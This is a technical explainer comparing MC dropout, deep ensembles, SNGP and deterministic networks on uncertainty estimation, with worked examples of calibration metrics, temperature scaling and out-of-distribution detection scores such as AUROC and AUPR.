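# Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SNGP and deterministic networks compared on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

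## How the four kinds of network produce a prediction and an uncertainty

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. People who act on these probabilities need to know when not to trust them, so no class should get a high probability when the classifier is likely to be wrong or when the input belongs to none of the classes. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this in either case. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, deep ensembles and the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) are three remedies that researchers often compare. The baseline is the deterministic network, an ordinary trained network that gives one fixed output per input in a single forward pass (one computation from input to output).

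The choice among the four methods matters when a system has to catch wrong predictions or unfamiliar inputs. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a weather chatbot. Users can type anything, so the chatbot has to decide in real time whether to answer or abstain. Running ten networks may be too slow for this, but a method that runs only one may miss unfamiliar inputs. How far either concern is justified depends first on what each method computes.

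### Logits, softmax and confidence

The hidden layers of a classifier turn the input x into a list of numbers, the features h(x). The output layer multiplies the features by a separate weight vector for each class to produce one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the first class gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 1) = 0.982. Confidence is the probability the classifier gives the class it predicts, here 0.982.

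This calculation does not compare the input with the training data. Confidence depends on how far the features lie from the decision boundary, where two classes have equal logits, and Liu and colleagues attribute overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs to this. An input unlike anything in the training set can have features far to one side of the boundary, and the softmax then returns a number near 1. Doubling every feature, for example, changes logits of 4 and 0 to 8 and 0 (ignoring any constant term in the output layer) and raises confidence from 0.982 to 0.9997. The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the known classes, so an even spread is the only way to express "none of these".

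A separate fault can arise earlier, in the hidden layers. Training favors features that separate the known classes, so the hidden layers can discard differences between inputs that do not help with this. Two quite different inputs may then end up with nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse. No output layer can repair it, because the output layer receives nearly the same numbers for both inputs.

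### MC dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random fraction of the hidden units to zero at each step, so that units cannot rely too heavily on one another. Engineers usually switch it off after training, which leaves a deterministic network. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) attribute the method's appeal to its simplicity, since training needs only standard dropout layers and the only extra computation is more forward passes at test time.

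To classify one input, the software draws a random mask that switches some units off, runs the network, stores the class probabilities, and repeats this T times with fresh masks. The prediction is the average:

p(y = c | x) ≈ (1/T) × [p(y = c | x, w₁) + … + p(y = c | x, w_T)]

Here w₁ to w_T are the sets of weights that the T masks leave active. *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* (Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu, 2019) used 30 passes, and Liu and colleagues used 10. Averaging lowers confidence where the passes disagree. If half of them give a class a probability of 0.98 and the other half give it 0.30, the average is 0.64, whereas it stays at 0.98 if every pass gives 0.98.

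Monte Carlo dropout can be read as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian treatment of a network gives every possible setting w of the weights a probability based on the training data (the posterior distribution), then averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a deep network. Gal and Ghahramani argued that applying random masks amounts to drawing w from a simpler distribution that approximates the posterior. In this distribution, each unit is on or off with a fixed probability, and the weights otherwise keep their trained values. The average over T passes is then a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate from random draws) of the Bayesian average.

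The main objection to MC dropout concerns how closely its approximation resembles the posterior, which determines how useful its uncertainty estimates are. Every sample is a copy of the same trained network with some units removed. Gillis and Trappenberg, drawing on work by Fort and colleagues, argue that these samples lie around a single mode of the loss landscape, one of many separate regions of weight space where training error is low. They conclude that MC dropout tends to understate uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The dropout rate is another difficulty because it controls both how strongly dropout constrains training and how much predictions vary between passes.

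Zhang and colleagues base the objection on how averaging predictions affects squared error. For a problem with two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the mean, which Zhang and colleagues call ambiguity. Suppose the correct value is 1 and two passes give 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The mean prediction is 0.7, and each pass is 0.2 away from it, so the ambiguity is 0.04. The squared error of the mean is 0.09, which equals 0.13 minus 0.04. If the members' average squared error stays the same, more disagreement therefore means a smaller error for the mean prediction. Zhang and colleagues extend the same identity to calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy.

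Ordinary dropout produces little disagreement in convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that neighbouring points of an image carry much the same information, so when a mask switches off one unit, its neighbours pass the information on. They tested this by dropping larger pieces of a 152-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The calibration error was 15.7 percentage points for the deterministic network, 9.3 for ordinary MC dropout, 3.1 for masks that removed whole blocks of layers, and 5.0 for a deep ensemble of five networks. The result fits their explanation, but accuracy changed along with diversity, rising from 74.7% with ordinary dropout to 76.2% with the block masks. The ensemble was more accurate than either, at 78.4%.

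### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the deep ensemble in 2017. It consists of M networks with the same architecture, each given its own random starting weights and trained separately to minimize the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows as the predicted probability of the true class falls. At test time, the ensemble averages the M networks' probabilities. The formula is the same as for MC dropout, with M trained networks in place of T masks. The original method also included adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed inputs to the training data. Zhang and colleagues left this out because it made both accuracy and calibration markedly worse in their tests.

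Networks with the same architecture and training data learn different functions when they start from different random weights, because many sets of weights let a large network fit the data well, and the starting point affects which set training reaches. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Fort and colleagues found that networks from different random starts reach distinct low-error regions of weight space with high-error barriers between them. Training makes these networks agree on familiar inputs, but they can disagree on others. For example, three ensemble members given an unfamiliar image may each assign 0.9 to a different one of three classes and 0.05 to each of the other two. Their average prediction is then one third for each class, even though each member is confident.

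It matters for this that the members are independent. BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer resources, has all members share one weight matrix and multiplies it by a small factor specific to each member. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that BatchEnsemble's members compute nearly identical functions, so the ensemble behaves more like a single network and detects unfamiliar inputs poorly.

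Because the members are independent networks, training, memory and storage all grow in proportion to M. Five members are common in practice, with diminishing returns beyond that, though Liu and colleagues used ten. Adding members may not prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, because each member has the same kind of output layer as a deterministic network, and its confidence still depends on how far the input lies from its decision boundary. If all members place an unfamiliar input far out on the same side of their boundaries, the averaged prediction is still highly confident.

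### Distance awareness

SNGP modifies a single network so that its confidence should fall as an input moves away from the training data. Lakshminarayanan co-wrote both SNGP papers and the deep ensemble paper.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the extended version of the 2020 work, derive this aim from a game between a model and nature. The model chooses its probabilities for every possible input. Nature then chooses how labels really behave. It must respect the training distribution where there are data and is free to do anything elsewhere. Scoring uses a rule such as the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, and the model tries to make its worst possible score as good as it can. The solution for K classes is

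p(y | x) = p(y | x, x familiar) × P(x familiar) + (1/K) × P(x unfamiliar)

The best prediction uses the trained network's probabilities for familiar inputs and an even spread over the classes for unfamiliar ones, weighted by the chance that the input is familiar. For example, if there are ten classes, the trained network gives one class a probability of 0.98, and the input has an even chance of being familiar, the best probability for that class is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.54. The same solution holds for the log score and for a wider family of scoring rules.

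The argument's weak point is its assumption that unfamiliar inputs are as damaging as possible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that spreading probability evenly across the classes is a conservative answer, which rests on this assumption and on the classes being distinct in meaning. If a network has a class for trucks but saw no pickup trucks in training, leaning toward "truck" when shown a pickup is sensible, but the worst-case solution rules it out.

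To apply the formula, a network needs some measure of how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some uncertainty score u(x), a single number computed from its predictions, rises with the distance between x and the training data: u(x) = v(d(x, training data)), where v is a monotonic function. They define this distance as an average over all training inputs, which can miss whether any of them are close to x. Suppose half of the training data sit at 0 on a line and half at 10. The average distance is 5 from the empty midpoint and also 5 from 0, where half the data lie. The 2020 version uses squared distance, which is worse because the average is 25 from the midpoint and 50 from 0. The Gaussian process that SNGP uses avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends chiefly on whether any training inputs are close to x.

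Making a deep classifier distance aware takes two changes. The Gaussian-process layer is meant to make the output respond to distance between features, and spectral normalization is meant to make distance between features reflect distance between inputs.

### The SNGP algorithm

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normal, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. SNGP uses the kernel exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the features of two inputs. The kernel equals 1 for identical features, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. After training, the function's variance is small near the training points and returns to its value before training far from them.

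An exact calculation would require inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training input. For 50,000 training images the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the cost of inversion grows with the cube of the number of inputs. SNGP replaces the kernel with random Fourier features. Before training, the software draws a random matrix W and random shifts b and freezes both. It then computes from the features h(x) a longer list

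φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) × cos(−W h(x) + b)

with D = 1,024 entries in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The number σ² sets the overall scale, and the product of two such lists approximates the kernel multiplied by σ². The Gaussian process thereby becomes an ordinary linear layer, with logits φ(x)·βₖ for class k and the weights βₖ as its only trainable part. The approximation leaves a trace, because cosines repeat. In a one-dimensional regression test the approximate process behaved much like an exact one but showed periodic ripples.

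As with a deterministic network, gradient descent trains the hidden and output weights together, using the usual classification loss plus a small penalty on β. After each step, spectral normalization uses a fast iterative procedure to estimate the spectral norm of each hidden layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If the estimate λ̂ exceeds a chosen bound c, spectral normalization multiplies the matrix by c/λ̂.

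In the last pass through the training data, the software also gathers a covariance matrix Σ for the output weights. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact posterior over β with a normal distribution centred on the trained values and takes its width from the curvature of the loss there. For two classes the inverse of the matrix is

Σ⁻¹ = τI + the sum over training inputs of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

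where I is the identity matrix, τ a constant from the prior and pᵢ the predicted probability. Each training input makes the weights more certain in the direction of its own features. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when pᵢ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when pᵢ is 0.99, so an input that the network already classifies with near certainty adds little. In the 2020 version Liu and colleagues kept one matrix per class and updated it as a running average. The 2022 version accumulates a plain sum and reserves the running average for endless streams of data. Strictly, the hidden layers should stay frozen while the matrix accumulates, but the researchers found that this made no significant difference.

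For a new input, one forward pass gives φ(x), the logits and the predictive variance

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

The variance is small if the training inputs covered the direction of φ(x). Otherwise, it stays close to its starting value. With D = 1,024, the calculation takes about a million multiplications per covariance matrix.

What remains is to turn uncertain logits into probabilities. In 2020 Liu and colleagues drew ten random sets of logits at the output layer and averaged the softmax results, which does not require running the rest of the network again. In 2022 they used a closed formula, the mean-field approximation, and found that it performed about as well:

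p(y | x) = softmax( logit(x) / √(1 + λ var(x)) ), with λ commonly set to π/8 ≈ 0.393

For logits of 4 and 0 again, a variance of 0 gives a divisor of 1 and a confidence of 0.982. At a variance of 10, the divisor is √4.93 = 2.22, which reduces the first logit to 1.80 and the confidence to about 0.86. The same divisor applies to every logit, so the predicted class does not change.

How far the variance can rise depends on σ². The 2020 version in effect fixes σ² at 1, so the variance approaches 1 far from the training data. By the formula above, a variance of 1 would lower the confidence in the example only from 0.982 to 0.967. In 2022 Liu and colleagues fitted σ on a small held-out part of the data. This works much like temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by one number fitted on held-out data. Confidence should also fall far from the training data because the logits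 shrink toward zero as the kernel between the new input and every training input approaches zero.

### The distance-preservation theorem and its condition

All of this concerns distance between features. If the hidden layers have already mapped an unfamiliar input onto familiar features, the Gaussian process will treat it as familiar. The theoretical case for spectral normalization rests on a result that Liu and colleagues take from Bartlett and colleagues. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input: hₗ(x) = x + gₗ(x). Suppose that the inputs and the features have the same number of dimensions. Suppose also that every correction gₗ has a Lipschitz constant of at most α, with 0 < α ≤ 1, which means that it never stretches the distance between two points by more than the factor α. Then for L − 1 blocks

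(1 − α)^(L−1) × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^(L−1) × d(x, x′)

Each correction can move two points toward each other by at most α times their distance, so at least 1 − α of that distance remains after each block. This lower limit prevents feature collapse, while the upper limit keeps small, meaningless changes in the input, such as pixel noise, from producing large changes in the features.

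The condition allows α = 1, but the lower limit is then zero, so a block can map different inputs to the same point. For example, the correction g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a block that uses it maps every input to the same point. The lower limit is positive only when α is below 1, and even then the limits can be very loose. With twelve blocks and α = 0.5, the distance between two inputs may shrink to 0.0002 of its original size or grow 130-fold.

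Networks used in practice do not meet the conditions. An image classifier usually has fewer features than the image has pixel values, so it must discard information, and Liu and colleagues accept that it cannot strictly preserve distance. They also think strict preservation is probably undesirable, because a tight bound pushes each block toward leaving its input unchanged, which limits what the network can learn. They tune c on validation data. One implementation from 2026 sets it to 6.0. If the corrections have a Lipschitz constant of 6, then 1 − α is −5, and the argument no longer gives a lower limit on the distance between features. The value of c also does not directly bound the correction, because other parts of a block, such as dropout and batch normalization, rescale its Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization therefore limits the weights with the aim of preserving distance, but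 whether it prevents feature collapse in a given network has to be tested.

Distance in pixels or words can also differ from distance in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence changes its wording very little but can reverse its meaning. Noise can change every pixel of a photograph without changing its subject. Liu and colleagues prove that some limits still hold as long as distance in meaning is well defined, but these limits loosen as the mismatch grows. The experimental evidence on spectral normalization is also mixed. In 2022 results on CIFAR-10, a network with the Gaussian-process layer but without spectral normalization scored almost the same as full SNGP.

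### The two-moons demonstration

The clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from two-dimensional problems, which can be plotted. The two-moons data consist of two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from each crescent and kept a third cluster, away from both, out of training. A second problem used two flat ovals that a straight line can separate. The network had 12 residual layers of 128 units. The researchers plotted uncertainty across the plane as p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the confidence. This value is 1 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0 at full certainty.

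The reference was an exact Gaussian process fitted directly to the coordinates. Its uncertainty was low on the crescents and high everywhere else, including on the third cluster. MC dropout with ten passes and a deep ensemble of ten networks were both uncertain in a band along the decision boundary and confident away from it, even far from any training point, so they assigned low uncertainty to the third cluster. The uncertainty of a network with the Gaussian-process layer but no spectral normalization still largely followed the boundary. SNGP's uncertainty was close to that of the exact Gaussian process.

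A related figure, using a six-layer network, shows the two components separately. Spectral normalization alone improved the features, but the ordinary output layer stayed confident far from the data. The Gaussian-process layer alone had a distance-aware output, but its features were degenerate and the network remained highly confident, especially near the cluster of unfamiliar points.

Two details of the set-up favour SNGP. The first layer expands the input from 2 dimensions to 128, so the network does not need to discard information, whereas an image classifier usually does. The dropout rate was 0.01, which switches off about one of the 128 units in each layer, so the ten passes can hardly differ. MC dropout might behave differently at the rates of 0.2 to 0.35 that Zhang and colleagues found best for ordinary dropout on their image data. The ensemble's failure is harder to attribute to the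 set-up, because its ten members were full networks and still made similar predictions far from the data.

### Several passes, and combinations

| Method | Networks to train | Forward passes per input | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 1 | 1 | Closeness to the decision boundary |
| MC dropout | 1 | T (10 or 30 in the work above) | Disagreement between random masks |
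| Deep ensemble | M (5 or 10 in the work above) | M | Disagreement between trained networks |
| SNGP | 1 | 1 | Closeness to the boundary, and distance from the training data |

MC dropout and deep ensembles need several passes through the whole network for each input. SNGP needs one and takes about as long to run as a deterministic network.

Liu and colleagues consider closeness to the decision boundary a suitable measure of uncertainty when test inputs come from the same source as the training data and the task is to find the ambiguous ones. They prefer distance from the training data when unfamiliar inputs are likely and a confident error would have serious consequences. The mean-field formula combines the two, since its logits reflect distance from the boundary and its variance reflects distance from the data. However, Gillis and Trappenberg point out that SNGP uses a single trained solution,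 so it cannot measure the disagreement between different solutions that a deep ensemble relies on.

The methods have different weaknesses, so they can be usefully combined. Leaving dropout on at test time lets one SNGP network produce many sampled predictions. Training several SNGP networks from different random starts and averaging their probabilities gives an SNGP ensemble, whose members can disagree and can each lose confidence far from the training data. Liu and colleagues recommend the SNGP ensemble wherever resources permit, though its M networks need M times the computation of a single one.

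## What accuracy, calibration error, AUROC, AUPR and latency measure

Researchers who compare the four methods usually report accuracy, calibration error (how far the predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies), AUROC or AUPR (how well an uncertainty score picks out unfamiliar inputs), and latency (the time taken per input). Accuracy is the share of test inputs classified correctly. A correct prediction counts the same at a confidence of 0.51 as at 0.99.

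A network can therefore become more accurate while its probabilities get worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the test images rose. The paper's explanation is that a large network soon classifies almost all its training images correctly. After that, it can reduce the training loss only by raising its confidence, so it becomes more confident on average, including on test images it gets wrong.

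### Calibration and ECE

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. In symbols,

P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

Nobody can check this condition directly, because confidence is a continuous number and few predictions in a test set share exactly the same value. Expected calibration error (ECE) is an approximation that sorts the predictions into B bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b, then

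ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_B/n) × |acc_B − conf_B|

Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 right, then makes 40 at 0.70 and gets 24 right. Its accuracies are 0.90 and 0.60, which differ from the confidences by 0.05 and 0.10. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Many papers would report this as 7%, meaning seven percentage points.

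Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. If the same network had got all 60 confident predictions and 32 of the other 40 right, its ECE would again be 0.07, but it would be underconfident instead of overconfident. This matters for MC dropout and deep ensembles, whose averaging helps an overconfident network but can make a calibrated one underconfident.

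### Weaknesses of ECE

The most obvious weakness of ECE is that a useless predictor can get a perfect score. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a predictor gives each a probability of 0.1, whatever the input. Its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Liu and colleagues reject ECE as a training loss for this reason. A low ECE is also of little use to a reader who doesn't know the accuracy.

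ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. If 50 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 are 80% right and another 50 at 0.8 are 90% right, a single bin has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.85, so ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in both bins, so ECE is 0.10. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins. Other researchers put the same number of predictions in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins, but they still have to choose the number of bins.

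ECE is also commonly criticised because a finite test set biases the estimate. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, the number correct will vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so the typical gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.03. ECE counts this gap as error in either direction. Splitting the 100 predictions at random into four bins of 25 raises the expected ECE to about 0.06, while 10,000 predictions in a single bin would lower it to about 0.003. Adding bins therefore reduces the underestimation caused by errors cancelling within a bin, but increases the overestimation caused by sampling noise. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) points out that the bias may also differ between models. A small difference in ECE between two methods may then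 reflect bias in the estimator instead of a difference in calibration.

ECE checks only the probability given to the top class. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) distinguishes this confidence calibration from class-wise calibration, which checks each class's probability separately, and from full calibration, which checks all the probabilities jointly. Suppose a skin classifier always gives 0.6 to "harmless mole", 0.3 to "rash" and 0.1 to "cancer". If 60% of the cases are harmless moles and 30% are cancer, its ECE is 0 even though it understates the chance of cancer by a factor of three.

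### NLL, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score judge each prediction against its true class and need no bins:

NLL = −(1/n) × the sum over test inputs of ln p(true class | x)

Brier score = (1/n) × the sum over test inputs and classes of (p(class | x) − t)²

where t is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is true, the input contributes −ln 0.7 = 0.36 to the NLL and 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 to the Brier score. If the third is true, the contributions are 2.30 and 1.34. The Brier score of one input can't exceed 2, whereas NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Ashukha and colleagues also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes it ten times smaller on a ten-class problem. Two papers' Brier scores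 are comparable only if both use the same convention.

NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class A with probability 0.7 and otherwise to class B. If a network gives class A a probability of q, its expected NLL is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The expected Brier score is also lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.42, compared with 0.50 at both 0.5 and 0.9.

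ECE lacks this property because probabilities other than the true ones can also bring it to zero. For example, a predictor that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of 0 and an NLL of 2.30. A network that is right on 95% of inputs, with a constant confidence of 0.97 and the remaining 0.03 spread evenly over the other nine classes, has a worse ECE of 0.02 but a better NLL of 0.31.

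A proper score measures both calibration and how sharply the network separates its right answers from its wrong ones. One such score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the example with an ECE of 0.07, this score averages 0.1555. Of this, 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.0055 comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The other 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.150 would remain even if the network reported exactly the right confidence for each group, and would shrink only if the network separated its right and wrong answers more sharply. Since neither part can be negative, the whole score is an upper limit on its calibration part, as Liu and colleagues note.

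### Alternatives to binned ECE

Researchers disagree over whether this mixture is a strength. Ferrer (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argues that calibration metrics should not be used to judge the quality of a classifier's probabilities. She recommends using the average of a proper scoring rule, preferably normalized to make it easier to interpret, and keeping calibration metrics only for diagnosing faults during development. *h-calibration* (2025) objects that NLL and the Brier score do not directly reflect calibration, because they also depend on how well the classifier separates the classes. In the example above, calibration accounts for less than 4% of the squared error, so a large improvement in calibration would barely change the score.

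Someone choosing a classifier wants useful probabilities, which a proper score such as NLL measures. A reader who wants to know whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time needs an estimate of calibration, such as ECE. Comparisons of uncertainty methods are usually meant for both readers, which is a reason to report NLL and ECE along with accuracy.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins, by testing whether a correction would improve the predictions. Its software splits the test predictions into five parts. It uses four of them to fit a function that maps the predicted probabilities to corrected ones, then measures how much the correction reduces a suitable loss on the fifth, and repeats this so that each part is held out once. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, no correction can improve on it, and the estimate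 stays near zero. An imperfect correction misses some of the calibration error, but on data it was not fitted to, it cannot on average overstate that error. The expected estimate is therefore a lower limit on the true error, whereas sampling noise pushes binned ECE upward. The same procedure can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which ECE does not.

Such estimators are hard to test because the true calibration error is unknown for real data. Berta and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to the predictions and labels of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers, then drew new labels from that model so that they knew the true error. With two classes, most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated the average absolute gap in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for variants of the new method. With more classes, when the error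 covers the whole list of predicted probabilities, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, but it typically recovered only about 70% of the true absolute error and 30% of the true squared error.

The case against bins is weaker for confidence calibration, which is what most comparisons of the four methods report. It depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, so the two-class results are more relevant. In those results, an ECE with 15 equally filled bins was statistically tied with V-ECE in its default form, and estimators fitted to the evaluation data were better than V-ECE at ranking eight models by their average absolute gap. All of these classifiers used tabular data, and Berta and colleagues warn that patterns of miscalibration may differ for other kinds of data.

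Lane stresses that any estimator's value varies with the test set. One remedy is bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets from the original with replacement and recomputes the measure on each. The spread of the results shows which differences are large enough to take seriously.

### Temperature scaling

Much of the miscalibration of a deterministic network is easy to remove. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

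p(class c | x) = exp(z_c/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

where z₁ to z_K are the logits. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly and one below 1 sharpens them. Engineers fit T by minimizing NLL on held-out data while leaving the network's weights alone. Suppose that on 100 held-out inputs one of the two logits is always 4 and the other 0, so that the confidence is 0.982, but the network gets only 88 right. The best temperature is very close to 2, which turns the logits into 2 and 0 and the confidence into 0.88. The calibration gap falls from 0.10 to almost nothing.

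Temperature scaling does not change accuracy, because dividing the logits by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that it is the only linear correction to the logits that never changes a predicted class. They also show that it works equally well on the logarithms of the probabilities, so it can be applied to a deep ensemble's averaged prediction, which has no logits of its own.

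Temperature scaling can reduce ECE greatly. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% before scaling and 1.26% after it for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ECE fell from 5.48% to 1.86%. So when a method has a lower ECE than an unscaled deterministic network, fitting a single temperature to that network might have reduced its ECE just as much.

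Ashukha and colleagues insist on comparing log-likelihoods only after giving each method its best temperature, because the ranking can otherwise depend on which methods happened to have a good temperature after training. On ImageNet, adding test-time augmentation (averaging predictions over altered copies of an image) to a deep ensemble worsened its log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it after scaling. With several architectures, conventional networks matched MC dropout and other Bayesian methods once all had been scaled. To avoid setting training data aside, the researchers split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half, scored the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. Even scaled log-likelihood doesn't measure uncertainty alone, since its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95.

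For temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test data come from the same source, so the fitted temperature may not calibrate confidence on data from elsewhere. The method can also fail on small samples. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out data, the best temperature is zero, which would turn every confidence into 1. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard. SNGP's tuned variance acts partly as a temperature, which complicates any comparison with an unscaled network.

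Dividing the logits by any finite temperature T leaves a network's predicted classes and accuracy unchanged, so the ECE of a ten-class network that is right on 95% of inputs approaches 0.85 as T grows. The ECE drops to zero only when the probabilities are exactly uniform and the network no longer prefers any class. Ashukha and colleagues describe an infinite temperature as the optimum for ECE for this reason, but large finite temperatures don't bring the ECE close to zero.

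Changing the temperature can reorder inputs by confidence, but only when there are more than two classes. With two, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the difference between the larger and smaller logits, so the input with the larger difference has the higher confidence at any temperature. In a three-class example from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the order reverses. In the first input, both of the other logits are 1 below the largest, and both classes gain a lot of probability when the temperature rises. In the second, one is only 0.1 below the largest and the other is 3 below.

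It is less clear how often temperature scaling changes the ranking in practice. Two inputs change places if their confidences cross at any temperature between 1 and the fitted one, which may include many more pairs than the same source suggests. According to that source, only a vanishingly small subset of inputs can benefit, those whose confidences tie at exactly the fitted temperature. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), the order of three images by confidence is A, B, C at T = 1, B, A, C at T = 0.3 and A, C, B at T = 3. Temperature scaling usually changes ranking-based measures far less than ECE, but a comparison with many classes should state whether the scores were computed before or after scaling.

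### AUROC for OOD detection

To detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, a system computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags those that score above a threshold. The score might be 1 minus the confidence, or the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Methods that make several predictions per input can also use the disagreement among those predictions as a score. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore separate the method that produces the predictions from the measure that summarizes them. If one paper scores an ensemble by entropy and another scores MC dropout by disagreement, the difference in their results may come from the method or the measure.

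At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

Suppose three OOD inputs have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three familiar inputs have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. As the threshold falls, the detector flags the OOD inputs at 0.9 and 0.6, then wrongly flags the familiar input at 0.5, then flags the last OOD input at 0.4. The ROC curve rises to a true-positive rate of 2/3, moves right to a false-positive rate of 1/3, and rises to a true-positive rate of 1. The area under it is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9, or 0.89. This equals the fraction of pairs in which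 the OOD input has the higher score, which is eight out of nine. In general, AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half.

AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. If every familiar input had an uncertainty of 0.01 and every OOD input 0.02, AUROC would be 1, even though the classifier would be almost certain about everything. A good AUROC therefore shows that some threshold would separate familiar from OOD inputs, but not that the predicted probabilities are sensible on OOD inputs.

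The OOD detection result also applies only to the pair of datasets tested. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible OOD score is the input's probability density under the OOD source divided by its density under the familiar one. This ratio changes whenever the OOD source changes, and it does not involve the classes.

### AUPR and class proportions

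The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. Precision is the share of alarms that OOD inputs caused, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. AUPR is the area under this curve. A common way to compute it is to multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that point and add the products. In the example, precision is 1 when the first and second OOD inputs are caught and 3/4 at the third, so AUPR is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92.

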